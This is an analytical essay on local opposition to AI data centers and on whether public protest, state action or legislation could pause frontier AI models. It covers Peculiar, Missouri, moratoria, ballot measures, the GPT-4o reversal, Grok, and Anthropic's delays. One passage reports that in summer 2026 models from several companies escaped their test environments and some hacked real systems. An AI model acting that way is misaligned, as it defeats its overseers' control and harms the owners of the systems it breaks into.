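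### Why opponents win

A large data center often needs land that the local government has zoned for farms or houses, so a council or county board must vote to approve the project. This gives local opponents a way to block it. National politicians who want more data centers have little control over these votes.

Voters can also remove local officials easily. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a data center, and the new board cancelled it the next month. In Warrenton, Virginia, every council member who had backed an Amazon project lost their seat. In the spring of 2026, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed most of the council members who had supported a data center. Tom's Hardware's *Almost 70% of voters in Missouri city vote to recall council member* describes a similar vote over tax breaks.

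A council usually loses little by refusing a data center. It gives up tax revenue and construction work, but a finished center typically employs only dozens to hundreds of people. Approving the project over local opposition can lose a politician the next election. Luders similarly weighed the losses from giving in against those from holding out for companies facing boycotts. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, points out that a company's threat to build elsewhere works on officials who want the investment. Residents who oppose the project would welcome the company's departure.

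The complaints are also concrete. Koyama and Chen (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, sorted arguments against data centers on Reddit. About 43% concerned the use of scarce resources and 34% concerned secrecy and the choice of site. Posts against data centers outnumbered posts in favor by 2.6 to 1. Reddit users are not typical of the country, but a Gallup survey in March 2026 also found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area. Residents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and home values, and they can have these worries without having an opinion about AI.

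Developers often ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements so that rivals don't learn where they plan to build. Iowa Public Radio's *Data center backlash unites some Missouri and Kansas towns* (2026) quotes the political scientist Jacob Montgomery, who sees some merit in this reasoning but says the secrecy comes "at a real cost in terms of public trust." In St. Charles, Missouri, residents spent part of 2025 trying to find out which company wanted 440 acres. The company was Google. A year later the city council unanimously passed a one-year moratorium on new data center applications.

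Opposition also crosses party lines. Among politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts by early 2025, 55% were Republicans, though many of those projects were in Republican states. Montgomery says that the left worries more about climate and water, and the right about property rights and local control. A political scientist at St. Louis University adds that these groups have different goals but can easily agree to pause and study the matter. They may find it harder to keep agreeing once a council starts writing permanent rules.

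### When opposition comes early

Miklian matched 2,191 projects to 603 local restrictions that governments in 445 counties adopted between January 2017 and October 2026, including 534 in 2026. Counties were most likely to adopt their first restriction within six months of a project's announcement, and restrictions adopted in that period were the most likely to prevent construction. At that stage a developer may have bought options on land but has usually not started building, so it can withdraw much more cheaply than the owner of a half-built nuclear plant could.

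The link between county restrictions and less data center construction is a correlation, and counties may find it easier to act early against projects that were already weak. Miklian expected restrictions to have the most effect where residents had organized first, but the largest gap in construction was in counties with no recorded opposition before the vote. He takes this as a sign that officials can act on their own. These counties also had less local news, though, so some may have had protests that no newspaper covered.

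Restrictions were more common next to counties that already had them. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes several governments that acted before anyone had proposed a project, including an Arkansas county whose moratorium runs through 2031. Such places may never appear in a list of blocked projects.

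### Peculiar, Missouri

In 2023 a technology company approached the leaders of Peculiar, a town of about 6,000 people south of Kansas City. *Peculiar Data Center*, a University of Michigan case study (Lewis 2026), reports that residents learned of the project in January 2024, but not the company's name. The developer, Diode Ventures, planned a $1.5 billion campus of up to seven buildings (Data Center Dynamics). Diode offered payments to local public bodies over 37 years, up to 1,000 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent jobs (*Harper Road Technology Park Updates*), or at least one permanent job for every $15 million of the planned cost.

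To allow the project, the town had added data centers to the permitted uses in its light industrial zone. Opponents could therefore stop it by getting the aldermen, the town's elected council, to remove that one provision.

Chad Buck, a real estate developer who lived nearby, started a Facebook group that grew to almost 1,000 people. The Press Herald reports that he and some neighbors visited Google's and Meta's sites in Nebraska, posted what they saw, and asked for contributions from people who had fought data centers elsewhere. The company behind the project met residents, sometimes in their homes. When that did not persuade them, it began talking only to the mayor and the town administrator, which angered people further.

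In August 2024 the aldermen sent the proposal back to the planning commission. In October the commission split 3–3 and made no recommendation. About a week later, at a hearing where 13 residents spoke against the project, the aldermen voted unanimously to remove data centers from the zone (Bassett, *Peculiar unanimously kills data center*). One alderman said the town's staff had compared data centers to computer manufacturing but left out the data centers' water and power needs. Mayor Doug Stark blamed pressure from a "boisterous and ill-informed group."

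The campaign very probably decided the outcome. The town had already changed its code to suit the developer, the mayor wanted the project, and half the planning commission did not vote against it even after months of protest. The aldermen's complaint about their staff may have been sincere, but it also gave them a way to change sides without admitting they had given in. Lewis cautions that a largely white, middle-class town may have had advantages that poorer communities lack.

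### From towns to states

State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and 14 states considered statewide moratoria, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state with a moratorium.

New York was the first state to impose a pause. Its legislature passed a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul chose to act on her own (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). On 14 July 2026 she signed an order pausing state environmental permits for new hyperscale (very large) data centers for up to a year. Her press release, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* (WebWire), also promises a plan to help towns get money from new developments. She evidently expects building to resume, so the order is a deferral.

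Republican governors have also changed course. Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit and a pause on connecting data centers to the grid. Jim Pillen of Nebraska cancelled a package of tax incentives in August, saying the companies could pay their own way, though he still called data centers a necessity. In Illinois, the Democratic governor, JB Pritzker, halted incentives he had signed into law in 2019.

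On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. The side favoring limits won 40 of them, according to Ballotpedia's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved 27 limits or statements of opposition, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria in Maine, and defeated 13 measures that favored data centers. Ballotpedia lists one exception, a proposed review requirement that voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected. Miklian counts 42 measures and 42 defeats for data centers, which conflicts with the Harwood result.

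The margin is wide, but 21 of the 40 results came from Ohio, and nine of the measures were not binding. Opponents also tend to get measures onto the ballot where they are already strong. In September, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections between candidates. The issue's effect is easiest to see in small places such as Warrenton, where one project can dominate a council race.

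### How developers respond

Developers argue that data centers bring tax revenue and construction jobs. Permanent jobs also matter to some towns, such as New Florence, Missouri, where a center under construction would bring 200 jobs to a town of about 700 people. In Otoe County, Nebraska, a resident who accepted a temporary ban still worried that it would discourage other businesses from coming.

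Many developers offer concessions. DC Blox moved its building farther from houses. Warrenton's staff attached 27 conditions to Amazon's plan. Other developers try to improve their public relations. In Bisnow's *Playing Catch-Up*, a publicist who works with the industry says it is "really behind" on a strategy for local opposition.

Developers can also go to another public body. The planning commission in Edgerton, Kansas, turned down a data center on 9 June 2026 (Ledonne 2026, *Data center proposal rejected in Edgerton, Kansas, following community pushback*). By late July the city council had unanimously overruled the commission and approved the $860 million project (Gaug 2026, *Edgerton approves data center over planning commission’s rejection and residents’ objections*). In Iowa, Linn County passed a data center ordinance in February 2026 after Google had shown interest in a site there.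 Google then said it would build on the same site through the town of Palo, which would annex the land and take the decision away from the county.

The law can help either side. A permit gives a developer rights under the rules in force when officials issue it, so a council that later changes its mind risks a lawsuit. Peculiar's aldermen went into a closed session on litigation right after their vote. By March 2025, opponents had also brought at least three lawsuits against a $24.7 billion project in Prince William County, Virginia, and a court had ordered Amazon's Warrenton project to stop for at least a year.

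State governments can also pass laws overriding local rules, which is known as preemption. Developers would then have to persuade one legislature rather than hundreds of councils, and Peculiar's aldermen would have had no vote. The risk for developers is that a state can also use its power to block data centers statewide, as New York did for large ones.

### Do blocked projects slow AI?

Opponents blocked or delayed 120 data center projects in the first half of 2026, about 3% of the estimated 4,000 or so planned in the United States. The share is much larger among the biggest projects. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the number blocked or delayed in the second quarter equaled more than half the number of large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period.

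Microsoft spent $41 billion on capital projects in the second quarter, and Alphabet, Google's parent, expected to spend about $200 billion in 2026, an average of $50 billion a quarter. Together that comes to roughly $90 billion in a quarter when opponents blocked or delayed $68 billion of projects. This comparison overstates the opponents' effect, because the companies' figure is money spent that year, while the projects' value covers many years of plans, some of which would have failed anyway.

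There is no good estimate of how much computing capacity opposition has blocked or delayed. CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* reports that the 25 projects cancelled in 2025 had a planned capacity of at least 4.7 gigawatts. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 11 gigawatts due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, but the causes it lists include shortages of power and grid equipment as well as opposition. The research firm SemiAnalysis agrees that some projects are late but disputes that half are.

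Reports on construction also seem to conflict. In February 2026, *Data Center Construction Drops Amid Record-Low Vacancies* (Innis, 2026) reported the first decline in the major North American markets since 2020, which it attributed to project delays. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* described rapid national growth. Both could be right if building is moving out of the established markets. The Pew Research Center found that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas, while 67% of planned ones are in rural areas.

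Whether losing a site slows AI depends on what else is scarce. If a company has sites for ten data centers but only enough chips and electrical equipment for seven, it can lose two sites and still build seven, though it loses the money it spent on those two. If it has equipment for ten but only seven sites, losing two means building two fewer data centers until it finds replacements. Companies probably face both situations in different regions. A site with a ready power connection is also much harder to replace than an empty field.

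Nobody has systematically tracked developers to their next site, and Miklian suggests this as future research. In individual cases, outcomes have varied. Tract found another site in Arizona within three months. Provident Realty Advisors withdrew a $1.3 billion plan in Chesterton, Indiana, in June 2024, met opposition again in neighboring Burns Harbor, and withdrew there in October.

A county's veto also covers much less ground than the European vetoes over GM crops did, because it keeps a data center out of only that county. By October 2026, restrictions had reached about 14% of American counties, and many were temporary. AI companies can train a model far from its users, so they can move more easily than most industries. Local opposition has therefore probably delayed and relocated many projects without yet slowing AI development much. Longer pauses in states with many projects, such as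 Virginia and Texas, would leave companies with far fewer places to build.

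## Which conditions hold for frontier AI models

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Blocking a data center may delay the next model, but it doesn't stop people from using existing ones. Between August 2025 and November 2026, four widely reported decisions did change which models or functions people could use, or when. Companies made three and a government made one.

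### Who changed what people could use

In early August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described work that depended on it. Lai concludes that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a protest about users' rights. The evidence for this is only a correlation between words about lost choice and words about rights, which people are likely to use together anyway.

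The protest very probably caused the reversal, because OpenAI had just presented GPT-5 as the better product. Reversing was also easy, since the company still had the old model. The campaign kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, until OpenAI retired it in February 2026, when by the company's own count only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The protesters also wanted to keep a model available, which is the opposite of what opponents of frontier AI want.

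Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women, and sometimes of children, so that they appeared nearly undressed. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X. The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January it said it had stopped Grok's account there from putting real people into revealing clothing. Public anger probably caused this change, largely because governments shared the anger and could block or fine the company. The company changed Grok but kept it available.

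The largest interruption in access to frontier AI models came from a government order with no visible connection to protest. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order "unprecedented" and gives national security as the stated reason. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

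On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced two delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It had also postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats the two as a single delay, but the first keeps finished models from the public while the second postpones the training of a new one.

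Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). However, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. The protest is very unlikely to have caused the delay, because the training had been due to start in November and Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September.

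Earlier criticism from researchers is a more plausible influence. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months, and the company competes for such people. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. Google's employees had influence over Project Maven for a similar reason. Amodei has an interest in presenting the delays as Anthropic's own idea, since a company that visibly gives in to critics invites more demands.

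### A simple description and a traceable harm

Critics of the neutron bomb could explain in half a sentence why it seemed wrong. Opponents of Grok's image editing could too, since it is easy to see what is wrong with a program that undresses strangers in photos. A frontier model is harder to sum up because one model may write software, help students with their homework and find security holes. Warnings of human extinction are simple enough, but they did poorly in the experiments on moving people to act.

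Some critics have therefore attacked a company's conduct. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. People can grasp an accusation of hypocrisy more easily than a probability of disaster, and the accusation fits Harrison's advice to stress injustice. But it gives readers a reason to prefer another company's model, whereas the campaigners want every company to slow down.

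Amodei describes AI differently, writing that its risks depend on the choices of the people who build and govern it, so the question is how to build it as well as whether to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. But a reader who accepts Amodei's description will probably support safety rules and reject a halt.

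The Grok images had identifiable victims and came from one company's product. CyberScoop reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their internal test environments, and that some hacked into real systems. These incidents could become trigger events, and unlike the cloning of Dolly the sheep, they are evidence about the technology in dispute.

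These incidents are less useful to campaigners than they look. Several companies were responsible, so a customer who leaves one for another achieves little. The models also escaped while the companies were testing them, so a campaign against their release would have come too late. To prevent such incidents, campaigners would have to win limits on training and internal use, which outsiders cannot easily see.

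### Coverage, polls and votes

Frontier AI gets heavy press coverage, and even tiny protests can attract some. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Michael Trazzi held a week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a company could too easily ignore a one-day protest. But coverage of AI's dangers does not always hurt the companies. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement.

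Polls have for some time shown majorities in favor of caution. Transformer cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Future of Life Institute poll that autumn, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. The institute campaigns for such limits, so its choice of question may have raised the figure.

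These polls do not measure how much people care. In a 2023 survey that Harrison cited, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue. AI has since become a much more prominent issue. CyberScoop writes that "a broad voter backlash" against AI, data centers and Silicon Valley's influence partly defined the November 2026 congressional elections. Democrats won both chambers, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority.

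Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favor safety rules did well. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Members of Congress can respond to all three without limiting how powerful a model a company may train. The election gave supporters of regulation control of the agenda in Congress, but it is weak evidence that voters want to stop frontier models.

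### Divided elites

The signers of the statement against Anthropic ranged from AI safety researchers to accelerationists, who want faster AI development. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Such a broad group attracts attention, but its members would struggle to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. They also have no formal power over the company, whereas Egon Bahr belonged to the governing party of the country that was to host most of the neutron warheads.

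The people who do have power also disagree, though less about whether to build frontier models than about who should control the pace of development. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two months later Amodei was asking for a law that would require testing and let the government block dangerous models.

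Some of this division is about business. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the technology industry had bet on Trump's initially hands-off policy. After his administration proposed to vet models, some in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation. They want predictable rules, which is different from wanting fewer models.

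Governments and companies also split over the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Campaigners can now ask Google why it will not make the same promises as its competitors, but those promises do not commit any signatory to stopping a model.

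Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major AI proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsor or status | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
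| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harms, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three was law in early December 2026, and a bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Trump might sign one, since his administration withdrew two models in June. But he can already restrict a model by letter, so he would gain little from a law that required him to follow a procedure.

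Amodei's support for regulation helps those who want a halt, because legislators can quote him when other companies call it unworkable. He also opposes a broad federal override of state laws and any weakening of companies' liability for harm, as Mowshowitz notes with approval. But he calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable," so lawmakers who want to appear responsible can adopt the rules he supports and go no further.

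### Who can refuse

In 1978 Carter would not produce the neutron bomb unless allies agreed to host it, so each hesitant government mattered. A frontier model needs no foreign base, because the company runs it on servers and releases it over the internet. A government that objects can at most keep the model from its own citizens, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok. In June 2026 an American decision cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including users in allied countries.

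A few foreign governments could still cause serious difficulty. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. If the Netherlands or Taiwan refused to supply American AI companies, it would affect all of them. But both rely on the United States for their security, and neither has a large movement demanding that it do so.

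The strongest veto point is therefore in Washington. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes the American arrangement as licensing in practice. A June 2026 executive order asked companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release and called this voluntary. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration had not published its framework when Conner wrote in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

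This veto point can block a model, but protesters cannot use it. Opponents of American nuclear plants could attend hearings and file lawsuits, and residents of Peculiar, Missouri, could speak before their aldermen voted. People outside the government and the companies cannot object under rules they have not seen. A law could open the process to them. Amodei wants blocking decisions to follow a "well-defined administrative process," and CyberScoop reports that he suggested letting a federal center decide when a pause is warranted.

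Companies may also make it easier to limit the effects of the next government order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider checking users' nationality. If Anthropic had known which users were American, it could have kept the models running for them.

### What a halt would cost

More than a billion people use AI, many of them for work or study. Shoppers could refuse the first GM foods without giving up anything they valued, but many AI users would notice at once if their model disappeared. In the GPT-4o campaign, users objected quickly even though the company offered a newer model in exchange.

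Harrison replies that limits on training future models would leave existing ones in place. This is a strong point, because few people will campaign for a product they have never used. It also suggests that a campaign has the best chance before a release, just as opponents of data centers have the best chance before construction. But businesses and patients may be counting on future models. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, went into AI because he thought it would speed up the search for treatments. People who would benefit from an undiscovered treatment cannot organize to demand it, but companies and governments can speak for them.

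The longer a company halts, the more ground it loses to competitors. Amodei calls a six-week halt "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead in six weeks. A year's halt would put it far behind unless its competitors stopped too. The 2023 letter that asked every company to pause for six months faced the same problem.

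One morning's rise in Anthropic's shares is weak evidence that investors do not punish a short delay, because rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption. The company also had existing models to sell and had stopped only one part of its research.

### Rivals, copies and speed

Amodei writes that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped alone and Chinese developers kept up their pace, models as capable as today's best American ones would appear in China within about a year. Even a ten-year American ban would then delay the technology worldwide by a year or less. The delay would be longer if Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, or if their government also slowed them down.

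Rivalry does not always save a project. Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner while Britain and France were building Concorde, but the American plane looked likely to lose money. Officials who believe that AI will decide military power will see a much larger loss in stopping it, just as NATO governments saw a large loss in giving up weapons while the Soviet Union was deploying SS-20s.

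Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so that anyone can run a copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of models released this way, although export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in June because it had kept the weights to itself. A campaign that persuades a company to withdraw a published model cannot remove the copies, so opponents have to stop the model before its release.

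AI also moves faster than most politics. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow. He says that four years ago models could barely write a sensible line of code, and now they write most of the code that the big AI companies use. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would begin around the start of 2029, after the companies had probably replaced their models several times.

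Companies can change software quickly, which can also help protesters. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in days, whereas Boeing could not have changed its airliner within a week. Quick concessions like this usually affect one product, while research continues.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate what several delays would achieve. He writes for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and wants it to slow down.

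| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| The same wait, lasting 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay achieves so little in this model because Anthropic's research continues during it. The 14-day wait achieves more because the calculation applies it to every new AI model. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. The estimates also depend on his group's view of how much AI speeds up its own improvement. Even so, they show that a pause can satisfy a public demand while making little difference to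 the technology.

### Protest against competition

PauseAI, an international group that wants a treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI, argues that many politicians accept its arguments but lack a reason to act because they hear little about the subject from voters. At a conference the group held in Brussels, a member of the European Parliament agreed with it and asked for more public support. On this view, a movement makes it safer for sympathetic politicians to act, and it has to exist before a trigger event creates the opportunity.

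Events since 2023 have strengthened part of Harrison's case. His main reason for pessimism then was that few policymakers saw AI as an existential risk, and it was unclear whether any supported a pause. Congress now has three proposals to let the government block dangerous models. He also noted that AI had not had a disaster like Fukushima, and the escapes of 2026 are at least a step toward one. But one of his reasons for optimism has weakened. He had thought the AI industry spent less on lobbying than the biotechnology industry did in the 1990s. In August 2025, Transformer reports, investors and AI executives launched a network of campaign groups with more than $100 million.

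The movement remains small. PauseAI says its largest protest, in London, drew 300 people, while 50,000 marched against the neutron bomb in Amsterdam. The campaign against GM crops succeeded without huge marches, but it could work through supermarkets and national vetoes. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate group PauseAI US, has said that people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting."

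Some people who worry about AI oppose a mass movement. The writer Anton Leicht argues that simplistic slogans would take it over and lead it to unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that AI safety advocates and broader anti-AI groups struggle to agree on issues such as data centers' water use. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replies that experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects. Many of the local campaigns against data centers have won by raising practical complaints like water use, but this has given them control only over sites, not over AI models.

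Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* makes the strongest case against expecting protest to work. He thinks that rivalry between states, profit, researchers' ambition and the habit of publishing results drive the spread of useful technologies. Protest may make it harder for one company or country to continue, but the others then have more to gain by continuing. He still thinks societies must try to contain AI, even though history suggests they will fail. His argument fits AI better than it fits nuclear power or supersonic flight, because AI is useful in almost every industry and costs little to copy.

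The argument is less convincing about training. Companies need enormous data centers and scarce chips to build a frontier model, so only a few can do it for now. Harrison argued that the United States could impose a temporary halt by itself because it controls this hardware. The June withdrawal showed that Washington can make one company switch off its models immediately, but not whether the government could stop an entire industry or would want to.

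Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that China matters for a longer halt, but they draw different conclusions. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping export controls, and says democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. Lifland would pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume research only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as possible. PauseAI also accepts that one country cannot pause alone for long.

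In September 2026 the White House announced steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments can evidently cooperate on AI, but a hotline would not limit what either country builds. The talks that led to the INF Treaty took six years, longer than the American lead over China, which Amodei estimates is at most about one year.
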